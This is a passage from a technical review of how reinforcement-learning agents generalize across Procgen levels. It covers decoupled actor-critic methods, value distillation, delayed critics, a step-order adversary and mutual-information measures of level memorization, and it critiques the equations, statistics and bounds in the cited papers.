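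Neither comparison proves that the advantage loss helps. If it had no effect, DAAC would be the same as a plain split, but it could still outperform AAC and DVAC because both train the policy's encoder on the value loss. The evidence that DAAC needs the advantage output comes mainly from the earlier failure of plain splitting, which Garcin and colleagues did not reproduce. They also added advantage prediction to the actor in PPO and two other algorithms and saw no noticeable change in performance. Advantage prediction did help PPO when combined with an extra objective that makes the critic's features reflect differences in value. That objective lowered scores when used alone but raised them sharply when the actor also predicted advantages.

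Raileanu and Fergus say they "lack a firm theoretical argument" for why predicting the advantage improves generalization. They suggest that the advantage may act as a regularizer by giving the network less reason to memorize episode lengths, or that it may depend more on the underlying state and less on a level's appearance.

### Putting value information back into the policy

Phasic policy gradient also has separate encoders for the policy and the value function, but it deliberately trains the policy's encoder to predict values. As Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, training alternates between two phases. The policy phase consists of several rounds in which each network trains on its own objective, while the algorithm stores the observations and their value targets $\hat R_t$. In the auxiliary phase,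 an extra value output on the policy network learns from all the stored data. The policy network then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\tfrac12\big(V_\theta(s_t) - \hat R_t\big)^2\Big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the action probabilities have moved since the start of this phase. It lets the features change while keeping the agent's behaviour nearly the same. Training the policy's encoder on value targets in this way is called value distillation.

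Phasic policy gradient generalizes well, which suggests that the value loss does not harm the policy's features under all conditions. In Raileanu and Fergus's experiments, DAAC scored higher than phasic policy gradient on unseen levels (162.3 percent of PPO's score, compared with 152.2 percent) but lower on training levels. Moon and colleagues found the opposite order on unseen levels, with DAAC at 136.7 percent and phasic policy gradient at 160.3 percent.

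Hyperparameter tuning may explain the reversal. Moon and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for all sixteen games and state that the original DAAC results used different ones for each game, but Raileanu and Fergus's appendix describes a single set that worked best overall. In either case, the ranking is too unstable to show whether value distillation is better than advantage prediction.

### Critics that learn later and from more data

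Moon and colleagues see the main problem in how the critic learns. With a fixed number of steps, each additional training level leaves less experience per level, so the critic relies more on memory. They measured this with stiffness, the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the value loss $J_V$ for two states $s$ and $s'$:

$$\rho(s,s') = \frac{\nabla_\phi J_V(s)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_\phi J_V(s')}{\|\nabla_\phi J_V(s)\|\;\|\nabla_\phi J_V(s')\|}.$$

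If the stiffness between two states is close to 1, an update that improves the prediction for one also improves it for the other. If it is close to 0, the update barely affects the other state, as in a lookup table. In agents trained with phasic policy gradient, average stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose to 200.

To restrain the critic, the researchers then lowered its discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995 and, in a separate experiment, penalized large predictions. Each change improved the average score across the Procgen games on both training and unseen levels. In BigFish, however, the predictions stopped growing too early and stayed inaccurate.

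The result for the discount factor doesn't fully fit the argument about episode length. With a factor of 0.995, the opening values of the two Ninja levels would be 8.87 and 7.78, a difference of about 1.1 points instead of 0.25, so recognizing the levels would reduce the critic's error more. The improvement is an average over games, so it doesn't refute the argument in Ninja's case, but it suggests that memorized episode lengths are only part of the critic's problem.

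Delayed-critic policy gradient, the method Moon and colleagues propose, restrains the critic through the timing of its updates and returns to a single shared encoder. In the policy phase, the network improves its policy on each new batch while a penalty keeps its value predictions from changing:

$$C_V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\tfrac12\big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(s_t)\big)^2\Big].$$

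In the less frequent auxiliary phase, the method learns the values from all the stored batches while a penalty limits changes to the policy. The value predictions therefore lag behind the improving policy. They were too low early in training but later caught up with the true values, unlike under the fixed penalties in BigFish. Stiffness was higher than with phasic policy gradient.

On unseen levels, the method reached 184.5 percent of PPO's score. It outperformed both decoupled algorithms in these experiments, even though its value loss trains the same encoder that the policy uses. This is strong evidence that value gradients do not always damage a policy's features. The schedule also matters, since PPO shares an encoder too but scored much lower.

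Part of the improvement could have come from better advantage estimates. To check, Moon and colleagues added a second critic with its own encoder and trained it as aggressively as in phasic policy gradient. They used this critic to compute the advantages, so the delayed value output affected only the features. This version still scored higher on unseen levels than phasic policy gradient in the four games the paper shows, so the delay seems to produce features that generalize better.

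### Which value information helps

Work on phasic policy gradient found that value distillation improves generalization. This seems to contradict a finding by Raileanu and Fergus, and later by Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) in *DRED*, that PPO agents with a shared network generalize better when their value loss is higher. Their finding suggests that it helps to have less value information in the features.

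Garcin and colleagues (2025) resolve this by dividing value information into two kinds. The first kind holds in every level. For example, a bomb directly in the agent's path lowers the value wherever it appears, and a policy also needs to know about it. The second kind is specific to a level, such as the link between a black background and a goal 24 steps away. Distillation can add either kind to the policy's encoder, but only the first is useful in new levels.

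They argue that the amount and diversity of the data determine which kind the encoder learns. One PPO batch may include only about a quarter of the 200 training levels. An auxiliary phase that combined 32 such batches would have 524,288 steps and almost certainly include every level. A value cue that works in a few levels but fails in the others would then raise the loss immediately.

To test this, they repeated an experiment by Wang and colleagues that varies the size of the auxiliary batch while keeping the number of updates the same. Scores and the amount of value information in the actor's features rose only when distillation used large, diverse batches. Information about the level's identity also increased with distillation, but mainly because of the additional updates. Similarly, predicting how the game changes from one step to the next helped phasic policy gradient and the delayed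 critic, which use large batches, but not PPO.

This account fits both groups of findings, but the evidence that the useful information is shared across levels is indirect. The researchers infer it from scores and total value information rising together. Large batches also don't guarantee that the information is shared, because all the data still comes from the same 200 levels, and a network with enough capacity can memorize a value for each of them.

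Decoupling doesn't remove value information either. In the same study, the actor's features in decoupled PPO contained 37 percent more of it than the features of shared PPO, even though they weren't trained with a value loss. The encoder extracted nearly the same proportion of the available value information, but the observations contained more of it because the separate critic's advantages guided the policy and so influenced which observations the agent collected. So the benefit of splitting the network can't come simply from the actor's features containing less value information.

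### How bootstrapped targets shape an encoder

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a different explanation for the harm from value gradients, one that would apply even within a single level. It concerns temporal-difference learning, in which a critic moves its prediction for one state towards the reward plus its own discounted prediction for the next state.

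They analysed a critic that stores a separate value for each state. Its error can be written as a sum of components, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of the matrix of transition probabilities between states. A component with an eigenvalue of 1 is the same in all states, while one with an eigenvalue of −1 changes sign, on average, at every step. After training time $t$, the remaining share of the error in a component is

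$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda_i)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$, the constant component of the error decays at a rate of 0.001 and the alternating component at 1.999, about 2,000 times faster. If the critic learned directly from complete returns, all components would decay at the same rate.

A neural network trained by temporal-difference learning has to fit targets that change sharply between states before it has learned the overall shape of the value function. Lyle and colleagues argue that this leads it to learn features that separate states, so an update for one state has little effect on the others. Their theory covers pure temporal-difference learning. PPO's usual targets, with $\lambda = 0.95$, lie between that and complete returns, so the effect may be weaker in PPO.

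They tested the idea with a measure called update rank. For a sample of transitions, they recorded how a training step on each one changes the network's output at all the others, then computed the approximate rank of the resulting matrix. A lookup table has full update rank because each update changes only one entry. If all updates have the same effect everywhere, the rank is one.

On Procgen games with 10 training levels, DAAC's value network had the highest update rank early in training, above both DAAC's policy network and PPO's shared network. In several games, including BigFish, Heist and Miner, the policy network had a much lower rank early on without gradients from the critic. This supports separating the networks, but for a different reason from the one Raileanu and Fergus give. The critic's gradients may make the encoder treat states separately even where episode length is not a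 factor.

If value training damages the features early on, a new network might do better by learning from the finished policy. Lyle and colleagues trained new networks to imitate the action probabilities of their PPO agents, without any value loss. The copies scored noticeably higher than the originals on unseen levels of BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight. But imitation also replaces a changing target with a fixed one, and the researchers credit both this and the removal of the value loss, so the experiment does not show how much each contributes to the gain.

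### Critics that receive the level index

In all these methods, the critic has to infer which level it is in. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the critic the number of the current level during training. The actor does not receive this number, so the agent can still play new levels that have none.

Their reasoning starts from a critic that can't distinguish an easy level from a hard one. Suppose a state looks the same in both levels, and the agent can take one of two actions. In the easy level, the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0.9. In the hard level, they earn 0.2 and 0. The first action is better in both, and once the agent usually chooses it, the critic's best single prediction is about 0.6. The wrong action in the easy level then looks 0.3 better than expected, and the right action in the hard level looks 0.4 worse. For a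 fixed policy, these errors cancel on average. But each update changes the policy that collects the next data, so the errors can still slow learning in a training run of limited length.

How much of this critic error reaches PPO depends on how the agent computes its advantages. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the part that remains. With the usual Procgen settings, $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the formula implies that about 98 percent of an error disappears if the error stays constant over a long stretch of play, but most of it remains if later views soon reveal the level and the error ends.

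The Procgen experiment covered all sixteen games, with ten runs per method and 25 million steps per run. Each agent trained on 200 fixed levels, half easy and half hard, with one parallel game for every level. One version of the critic used the level number to rescale and shift its features, and the other had a separate output layer for each level. The researchers measured performance on the training levels and 600 unseen levels per game, and scored it relative to PPO with an ordinary critic.

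| Critic | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 100 |
| Rescaled features for each level | 116.5 | 121.2 |
| Separate output for each level | 124.2 | 140.8 |

These scores are not comparable with those from easy mode because half the levels are hard. The gains vary widely between games. With separate outputs, the return on unseen levels rose from 4.44 to 8.97 in BossFight, where agents with the ordinary critic collapsed late in training, but fell slightly in Heist and Plunder. Agents with separate outputs still memorized the training levels. In Maze, the return rose from 1.23 to 1.49 on unseen levels and from 5.21 to 5.96 on training levels, so the generalization gap grew.

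The improvement on Procgen has two plausible causes. One is more accurate advantage estimates, which Liu and colleagues emphasize. The other follows from the argument about the Ninja levels. The actor and critic shared an encoder in this experiment, and when the critic receives the level number as input, training it does less to make the encoder represent the background.

The second cause can't explain the results on BipedalWalker, a simulated walking task in which the actor and critic had separate encoders. After training on 100 terrains, agents with an ordinary critic averaged a return of 90.7 on 100 unseen terrains. Rescaling the critic's features raised the average to 155.6, and separate outputs raised it to 190.4. When the researchers gave the terrain number to the actor as well, returns fell sharply on both the training and the unseen terrains.

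## Hiding the order of steps within an episode

In DAAC, the value loss does not update the policy's encoder, but the encoder can still pick up level-specific cues as it learns to act. Raileanu and Fergus therefore added an adversary to the policy network, creating invariant decoupled advantage actor-critic (IDAAC). The adversary receives the features of two observations from the same episode and predicts which came first. It never receives a level label or compares two levels, although Raileanu and Fergus present it as a way to make the features invariant to the level and, in the abstract, claim invariance to "task-irrelevant properties" in general.

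### How the adversary works

Let $f_i$ and $f_j$ be the policy encoder's features for two observations $s_i$ and $s_j$ from one episode. A discriminator $D$ takes the two feature vectors in this order and outputs the probability that $s_i$ came before $s_j$. The encoder's loss is

$$L_E = -\tfrac12 \ln D(f_i,f_j) - \tfrac12 \ln\big(1 - D(f_i,f_j)\big).$$

The encoder's loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the discriminator gives each order a probability of 0.5. It rises to 1.20 when the discriminator gives either order a probability of 0.9, whether or not that order is correct. Training therefore does not push the encoder to make the discriminator confidently wrong.

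The policy network maximizes the DAAC objective minus a weighted penalty:

$$J_{\text{IDAAC}} = J_{\text{DAAC}} - \alpha_i L_E.$$

If the discriminator computes $D$ by applying the logistic function to a score $u$, the derivative of $L_E$ with respect to $u$ is $D - \tfrac12$, so the training signal is strongest when the discriminator is most certain. With a reversed gradient, the signal instead fades when the classifier becomes almost perfect.

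In each round, the algorithm updates the policy network with the discriminator held fixed, then updates the discriminator with the encoder held fixed. The value network has no adversary, so it can still learn how many steps remain in each level.

### A problem in the printed loss

The paper gives the discriminator's own loss as

$$L_D = -\ln D(f_i,f_j) - \ln\big(1 - D(f_i,f_j)\big).$$

Both terms contain the same pair in the same order, so this loss is exactly twice the encoder's. A discriminator that minimized it would learn to output 0.5 every time, because that gives a loss of 1.39, while a correct answer with a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.41. Both networks would then minimize the same objective, so the training would not be adversarial.

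A working version reverses the pair in the second term. If $s_i$ is always the earlier observation, the loss becomes

$$L_D = -\ln D(f_i,f_j) - \ln\big(1 - D(f_j,f_i)\big).$$

Guessing still gives a loss of 1.39, but a discriminator that gives the correct order a probability of 0.9 both times now has a loss of only 0.21. Shuffling the pairs and labelling each with the correct answer would have the same effect.

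Raileanu and Fergus describe a cross-entropy loss that trains the discriminator to predict which observation came first. This description matches the working version of the loss, so the printed formula is probably a misprint, although the pseudocode in their appendix also uses a single pair in both terms. It is unclear from the paper alone which loss produced the results, but readers can check the released code. With the printed loss, the discriminator's output would drift towards 0.5, the signal to the encoder would fade, and IDAAC would become almost the same algorithm as DAAC.

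### From step order to level identity

The argument for the adversary has three links:

1. If the discriminator cannot tell which observation came first, the features carry no information about how many steps remain.
2. Levels differ in length, and the agent sees only part of a level at a time. Features that show how many steps remain therefore also contain information about the level's length.
3. The length is specific to the level, so features without this information depend less on the particular training levels.

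Raileanu and Fergus found some evidence for the second link. They recorded the values that PPO agents predicted for the first observation of 200 training levels in Climber, Jumper and Ninja. An agent that has not memorized the levels should predict similar values for all of them. The predictions generally varied less when agents were trained on more levels. Agents trained on few levels had apparently learned a separate value for each first observation.

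A feature can hide the order of two frames from the discriminator and still reveal roughly how many steps remain in the episode. Suppose a feature is 1 in the middle third of an episode and 0 in the first and last thirds. If two random frames have different values, the frame with the 1 is equally likely to come first or second, so the discriminator can only guess their order. But in a 30-step episode, a 1 means that between 10 and 19 steps remain.

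The second link wrongly equates the number of steps remaining with the number already taken. Either number reveals the order of two frames, but the number of steps taken does not reveal the level's length. The penalty therefore discourages the encoder from recording a step count that advances identically in every level, just as it discourages memorizing level lengths.

The third link holds only partly, because levels can share a length. If the lengths of 200 levels were spread evenly between 24 and 50 steps, the range of the two Ninja levels, about seven levels would share each of the 27 possible lengths. Knowing the length would then give about 4.8 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify a level. Episode length also depends on the agent, which may die early in a level it later learns to finish.

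A larger problem is that the penalty does not discourage features that stay constant throughout an episode, because they contain no information about the order of frames. Suppose the encoder recognized each training level and put its number into the features of every frame. For any two frames of level 17, the discriminator would receive 17 both times, which would not help it order them. The penalty would be at its minimum even though the features identified the level completely. The penalty also does not discourage encoding a background colour that stays the same throughout the episode. In some games the background shifts slightly as the agent moves, and the penalty can then act on the shift but not on the colour.

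| Information in the features | Reveals which frame came first | Identifies the level | Useful for choosing actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the level | No | Completely | Only for memorized routes |
| Constant background colour | No | Often in part | Only for memorized routes |
| Memorized number of steps remaining | Yes | In part | Rarely |
| Timer on the screen, as in Plunder | Yes | No | Sometimes |
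| Whether the agent has collected a key, as in Heist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distance to the cheese in Maze | Usually | In part | Yes |

Only the memorized number of steps remaining fits the penalty's purpose well. The penalty does not act on the cues in the first two rows, which identify a level most directly.

### When progress matters

In Heist, the agent has to collect coloured keys and open locks on the way to a gem. At a junction with a key to the left and the matching lock to the right, it should turn left if it does not have the key and right if it does. The key disappears from the maze when the agent picks it up, so a frame without the key in the maze must be later than a frame with it. If the agent collects the key halfway through the episode, half of all random pairs of frames will show the key in the maze in only one frame. A discriminator that uses only this cue orders all of those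 pairs correctly and half of the others, or 75 percent overall.

The penalty therefore encourages the encoder to hide whether the agent has the key. If the encoder dropped this information, the policy could not choose the correct turn at the junction. The encoder could instead compute the correct turn and pass on only "left" or "right". If the key lies to the left in half of the levels and to the right in the other half, the turns do not reveal the order to a discriminator that receives pairs from all levels. A perfect policy is then still possible, but the encoder has to determine the turn entirely by itself.

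Sometimes even this is impossible. In a platform game with most of its pits near the end, jumping might be right on 10 percent of the earlier frames in the pairs and 30 percent of the later ones. If the discriminator can do no better than guess, the bound for two levels with different shares of jumps also applies to earlier and later frames, so the error rates on the two groups add up to at least 20 percentage points.

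In Maze, the agent sees the entire maze, so it can judge its distance to the cheese from the corridors without recognizing the level. This distance generally shrinks during a successful episode, so it reveals the order of the frames, but the agent needs the same information to plan a route.

### What the adversary adds to DAAC

IDAAC is DAAC with an added adversary, so comparing the two isolates the adversary's effect. Raileanu and Fergus trained both on all sixteen Procgen games with ten random seeds. The table gives the PPO-normalized scores with standard deviations.

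| | DAAC | IDAAC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 131.0 ± 6.1 | 132.2 ± 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Unseen levels | 162.3 ± 6.2 | 163.7 ± 6.1 | 1.4 |

If the runs are independent, the 1.4-point difference on unseen levels has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to 7 points, so the adversary could have improved performance modestly or worsened it somewhat. With this much variation, the researchers would have needed about 300 runs of each method to reliably detect a true difference of 1.4 points.

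The scores also don't establish that the adversary mainly improves generalization, since the training score rose nearly as much as the score on unseen levels. On unseen levels, IDAAC exceeds PPO by 63.7 points, and DAAC, which has no adversary, exceeds it by 62.3.

The results for individual games are more favourable. On unseen levels, the adversary raised the mean score in twelve games and lowered it in three, with one tie. If it had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5 percent of the time. The largest rises in raw points were from 16.5 to 20.2 in BigFish, from 33.9 to 37.0 in StarPilot, and from 18.4 to 20.9 in Plunder. Each rise is more than three times its standard error, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. In the other thirteen games, the mean changed by less than one point.

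The hyperparameter search weakens this evidence. The researchers tried six penalty weights and reported results for the one that worked best overall, but they did not state which levels they used to choose it. If they chose it using the same scores they reported, the best of the six weights would tend to look helpful even if the penalty did nothing.

Decoupling may have left little timing information for the adversary to remove in most games, since the encoder is no longer trained on the value loss, which rewards it for recording how many steps remain. An adversary might matter more in ordinary PPO, where the encoder is still trained on that loss, but Raileanu and Fergus did not report that combination.

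Their test with altered backgrounds does not isolate the adversary either, because they credit DAAC and IDAAC together with the more stable features.

### The smallest weight in the search

Raileanu and Fergus tried six values for $\alpha_i$: 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The smallest worked best on Procgen, so the best weight could lie below the range they searched. A weight of zero would turn IDAAC back into DAAC. The paper gives no scores for the five larger weights, so it is unclear whether they hurt performance or merely failed to help.

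The penalty's weight of 0.001 makes it weak. The derivative of its term with respect to the discriminator's score never exceeds 0.0005. If the discriminator had been 90 percent sure of the order, making it completely uncertain would improve the policy network's objective by about 0.0005. The entropy bonus, which has a weight of 0.01, would contribute as much if the policy's entropy rose by 0.05. These figures do not show how far each term moves the encoder, which depends on gradients that the paper does not report. But a penalty this small is unlikely to force the encoder to discard information it needs for play, and in Heist the mean score rose slightly.

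Raileanu and Fergus ran the same search on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, and catching a ball in a cup. At the start of each episode, the simulator picked a natural or synthetic video to play in the background. On these tasks, the best weight was 0.1, which was a hundred times larger than on Procgen and inside the range they searched.

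Level length cannot explain this choice, because all episodes in this suite last the same number of steps. The moving background may explain it. If a video always plays from the same starting point, its frames reveal how far the episode has progressed, so an encoder that hides the order has to ignore at least some of the video. The adversary would then remove a distraction directly.

The larger weight does not measure how much the adversary helped. The search also led to a smaller advantage weight for these tasks (0.1 instead of 0.25) and to updating the value network only once every 32 policy updates. With these settings changed, the same penalty weight may have a different effect. DAAC and IDAAC both outperformed PPO with the video backgrounds, but the paper shows these results as learning curves, without a table quantifying the adversary's contribution.

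### Where the researchers expect gains

Raileanu and Fergus describe the focus on remaining steps as a limitation of their work. They expect the largest gains in tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, has a set of goal states, and plays episodes of varying length, such as navigating different layouts. They do not expect hiding the remaining steps to help with every problem, and they suggest looking for other auxiliary losses that teach more general behaviour.

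The individual games do not clearly follow this pattern. For their analysis of opening values, the researchers picked Climber, Jumper and Ninja because the agent sees only part of each level and the lengths vary widely. The adversary did not raise the mean score on unseen levels in Ninja or Jumper. Ninja had room for improvement, because in a separate comparison Raileanu and Fergus report 7.3 for DAAC with 200 training levels and 8.8 for PPO with 10,000. The largest rise came in BigFish, where the agent is a fish that grows by eating smaller fish and has no route to find.

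## How much a representation reveals about its training level

A step-order penalty costs an encoder nothing if it writes the number of the current level into the features of every frame. To detect this kind of memorization, researchers have to measure how much the features reveal about the level. Their measure is level information, the mutual information between the features $Z$ and the identity $L$ of the training level that a frame comes from:

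$$I(Z;L) = H(L) - H(L\mid Z).$$

$H(L)$ is the uncertainty about the level before looking at the features, and $H(L\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Level information is the difference between the two. For 200 equally common levels, $H(L)$ is ln 200, or 5.3 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Level information equals $H(L)$, its maximum, if the features always identify the level, and it is zero if the features have the same distribution in every level. An adversarial penalty that treats each level as its own domain is meant to bring it to zero.

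### Two ways to estimate level information

The first method trains a classifier to predict the level from the features. If $p_\theta(i_n\mid z_n)$ is the probability it gives to the correct level of frame $n$, the estimate over $N$ frames is

$$\hat I = \ln 200 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(i_n\mid z_n).$$

A classifier that always gives the correct level a probability of 0.5 yields an estimate of 4.6 nats, and one that always gives it 0.05 yields 2.3. On frames outside the classifier's training data, the estimate is too low on average, because a classifier can fail to use information in the representation but can't add any. Garcin and colleagues used a linear classifier in their 2023 study of level sampling, so their estimates can leave out cues that only a nonlinear combination of features would reveal.

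The second method compares distances between feature vectors and needs no classifier. For each vector, it finds the third nearest neighbour from the same level, then counts how many vectors from any level lie within that distance. If nearly all of them come from the same level, the features separate the levels well and the estimate is high. Garcin and colleagues used this method in their 2025 study of actors and critics, with 4,096 frames per agent, or about 20 per level. They report broadly the same results with other numbers of neighbours and other distance measures.

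Nearest-neighbour estimates are less reliable for raw images. Features computed from an image can't contain more information about the level than the image does, but the estimates were sometimes higher for the features. So when the researchers calculated the share of the available information that an encoder extracts, they capped it at 100 percent.

### Level sampling and the generalization gap

In the 2023 study, Garcin and colleagues trained PPO on 200 easy-mode Procgen levels and varied how the algorithm chose the next level to play. Uniform sampling picks all levels equally often. Value-loss sampling, the method of *Prioritized Level Replay*, favours levels where the critic's predictions are far from the actual returns. A third rule uses the level classifier to directly reduce the information that the representation carries about the training level. The classifier's training signal never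 reached the encoder, so the classifier could influence the agent only through the choice of levels.

Value-loss sampling should also reduce the information a representation carries about its training level. A critic that predicts values almost perfectly in one level has probably learned to recognize that level, and this method selects such levels less often. Less of the agent's training data then comes from levels that its features already identify.

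The table shows how often the classifier identified the correct level, averaged over the sixteen games. The last column uses Fano's inequality to give the minimum information about the level that the representation must contain to allow that accuracy, assuming all levels are equally common.

| Sampling rule | Accuracy | Compared with guessing | Level information, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 49% | 98 times | 1.9 nats |
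| Value loss | 34% | 68 times | 1.2 nats |
| Level information | 23% | 46 times | 0.7 nats |

Even the lowest accuracy is high for a linear classifier that has to choose among 200 levels from the features of a single frame. The rules rank in the same order by accuracy as by generalization gap, and the rule that targets level information has the smallest gap.

Across all games and methods, the rank correlation between estimated level information and the gap was 0.53 (Kendall's τ). In about three quarters of pairs of results, then, the one with more level information also has the larger gap. The reported p-value is below $10^{-34}$, but many of the points come from the same games and aren't independent. The analysis also uses raw returns, which differ in scale between games. Agents score over 30 in StarPilot but at most 10 in Maze, so part of the correlation could reflect differences between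 games.

Comparing individual games is more informative. In BigFish, adaptive sampling reduced the classifier's accuracy from 80 percent to under 20 percent, the generalization gap shrank significantly, and scores on unseen levels rose. Many BigFish levels look alike, and the researchers suggest that adaptive sampling selects the few with distinctive backgrounds less often. In Maze, the agent needs to know the layout, which also identifies the level. Accuracy there stayed above 80 percent under every sampling rule, and the gap barely changed.

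The rule that targets level information narrowed the generalization gap, but the drop in training returns outweighed that benefit. Value-loss sampling slightly improved returns on training levels and improved them more on unseen levels. Mixing the two rules was only marginally better than value-loss sampling alone.

Garcin and colleagues also tried increasing the number of levels. They used a grid world where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, and where moss becomes more common near the goal. They trained a generative model on 512 training layouts to produce similar ones. Agents trained on both the original and the generated layouts earned 1.25 times the return of the next best method on held-out layouts, over three training runs. Other generators placed tiles without preserving the link between moss and the goal. Agents trained with them had small generalization gaps, but only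 because they also did poorly on the original layouts.

### Actor and critic after decoupling

Raileanu and Fergus proposed decoupling because training an encoder to predict value rewards it for recognizing levels. Garcin and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether separate encoders differ in how well they recognize levels. The table compares each encoder of decoupled PPO with the single encoder of ordinary PPO on Procgen.

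| Information in the features | What it makes possible | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, $I(Z;L)$ | Identifying the training level | −20% | +35% |
| Value, $I(Z;V)$ | Predicting the return | +37% | +41% |
| Action, $I((Z,Z');A)$ | Inferring the action between two consecutive frames | +23% | −48% |
| Next features, $I(Z;Z')$ | Recognizing that two frames are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

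The actor's encoder extracted 52 percent of the level information available in the observations, compared with 65 percent for the shared encoder. But in phasic policy gradient, the share rose from 70.0 to 75.5 percent after decoupling, and in delayed-critic policy gradient it stayed at about 77 percent. Both of these algorithms train the actor's encoder to predict values, which may explain the difference. They also scored higher than PPO, so an actor with more level information can still generalize better.

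Garcin and colleagues explain the specialization with an imaginary assembly line. The agent has to accept good parts and reject defective ones, and an episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. Each level has its own types and number of parts. To act optimally, the agent needs features with only two values, "accept" and "reject".

A critic instead needs the number of remaining parts, which depends on the level. That number does not show whether the current part is defective, so an actor that received only the critic's ideal features would do best to reject every part, since that at least keeps the episode going. A shared encoder with limited capacity may therefore be unable to serve both tasks well.

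The example also shows how value prediction can add level information. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(Z;L) = \big[I(Z;V) - I(Z;V\mid L)\big] + I(Z;L\mid V).$$

The term in brackets is the part of the representation's information about value that depends on the level. If this term grows while the last term stays the same, the representation's information about the level grows by the same amount.

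### Why zero is sometimes out of reach

Even ideal features can contain some information about the level. Garcin and colleagues prove that $I(Z;L)$ is positive whenever some feature value occurs more or less often in one level than on average, provided that the observations themselves reveal something about the level. On the assembly line, the "reject" feature occurs as often as defective parts do, so if one level has more defective parts than another, seeing "reject" makes that level slightly more likely.

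A representation can reveal very little about its training level. If two levels are equally common and have defect rates of 30 and 10 percent, the same proportions as in the earlier example of running and jumping, the accept-or-reject feature contains only 0.03 nats of information about the level. Identifying the level takes 0.69 nats.

The lemma is therefore a reason not to aim for exactly zero level information, but it does not explain the high values in trained agents or show how much of PPO's level information is unavoidable. The unavoidable share could be large in Maze.

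### Auxiliary losses and data collection

Researchers can change how much a representation reveals about its training level by adding an auxiliary loss, an extra prediction task or constraint that shapes the encoder. Garcin and colleagues tested four such losses on the actor. Data augmentation alters the images, dynamics prediction trains the encoder to predict how the game changes from one step to the next, advantage prediction is the extra output of DAAC, and MICo makes distances between features reflect differences in value.

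The table shows the percentage of the available level information that the actor's encoder extracted. All results use separate encoders for the actor and critic. The standard errors are 2 to 3 percentage points.

| Loss added to the actor | PPO | Phasic policy gradient | Delayed-critic policy gradient | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 75.5 | 76.4 | |
| Data augmentation | 54.3 | 74.9 | 76.7 | Higher in all three |
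| Dynamics prediction | 61.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | Tended to be higher in the two phasic algorithms |
| Advantage prediction | 53.2 | 63.3 | – | No noticeable change |
| MICo | 84.7 | 85.8 | 74.3 | Generally lower |

The results for dynamics prediction and MICo mostly fit the idea that less level information is better. Dynamics prediction improved scores only in the algorithms where it lowered the actor's share, and MICo raised the share sharply in two algorithms and generally hurt performance. The results for data augmentation and advantage prediction don't fit. Data augmentation improved all three algorithms but barely changed level information, and advantage prediction lowered level information by 12 points in phasic policy gradient without noticeably changing scores.

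Garcin and colleagues advise against losses that increase the actor's level information. They also suggest that the quantity an auxiliary loss predicts matters less than whether the encoder learns something about it that holds across levels.

A loss on the critic can affect a separate actor by changing which observations the agent collects. In most cases, adding MICo to the critic made the collected observations more informative about value, and adding dynamics prediction made it easier to infer actions from them. This bias in data collection generally lowered performance. It may also explain why adding MICo to PPO's critic helped only when the actor also predicted advantages, since that combination made the observations less informative about value than MICo alone did.

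Level information should be an exception, because the policy doesn't choose which level it plays, and estimates of how much level information the observations contain hardly varied. But when MICo was added to PPO's critic, the share of this information that the actor's encoder extracted still rose, from 52.3 to 60.4 percent. The increase therefore apparently came from the critic's advantage estimates rather than from more level information in the observations.

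### Correlation and cause

Agents whose representations reveal more about the training level often have a larger generalization gap, but Garcin and colleagues did not vary this information alone in either study. Changing the sampling rule also changes which levels the agent practises on, and adding an auxiliary loss affects everything the encoder learns. A third factor could also increase both the information and the gap. For example, more updates on the same levels give an agent more opportunity to memorize routes and to learn features that identify levels, even if its policy never uses those features.

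The sampling rule that targets level information is the closest to a direct test, and it produced the smallest gap between training and test returns. But it also lowered training returns, which can shrink the gap even if test returns don't improve.

An adversary on the features did not improve generalization in the jumping game of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, which is evidence against a simple causal link between level information and generalization. A stronger test on Procgen would train the same agent with level adversaries of several strengths and, for each game, compare the level information in the agent's representation with its returns on unseen levels.

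### A bound on the gap and its numbers

A theorem could provide what these experiments lack, if it proved that low level information guarantees a small gap. Garcin and colleagues present one in the 2025 study:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z;L)}.$$

$|L|$ is the number of training levels, and $D$ is a constant chosen so that every value lies between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. In $I(Z;L)$, $Z$ includes only the actor's features.

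In Maze, returns lie between 0 and 10, so $D$ is 20. With 200 levels and the largest possible level information, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\cdot 20^2}{200}\cdot 5.3} \approx 4.6.$$

Subtracting 5 from every return leaves the gap unchanged but shifts the returns to between −5 and 5. $D$ is then 10, and the bound falls to 2.3. But Raileanu and Fergus measured a gap of 3.6 for PPO in Maze. This exceeds the bound, which is supposed to hold for any policy, so something must be wrong.

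Suppose an agent plays a memorized route if it recognizes the level and stands still otherwise. It earns 10 on every training level and 0 on new ones, so its gap is 10. With 10,000 training levels, the level's identity carries at most 9.2 nats of information and the bound shrinks to 0.43, but the agent's gap is still 10, which contradicts the bound.

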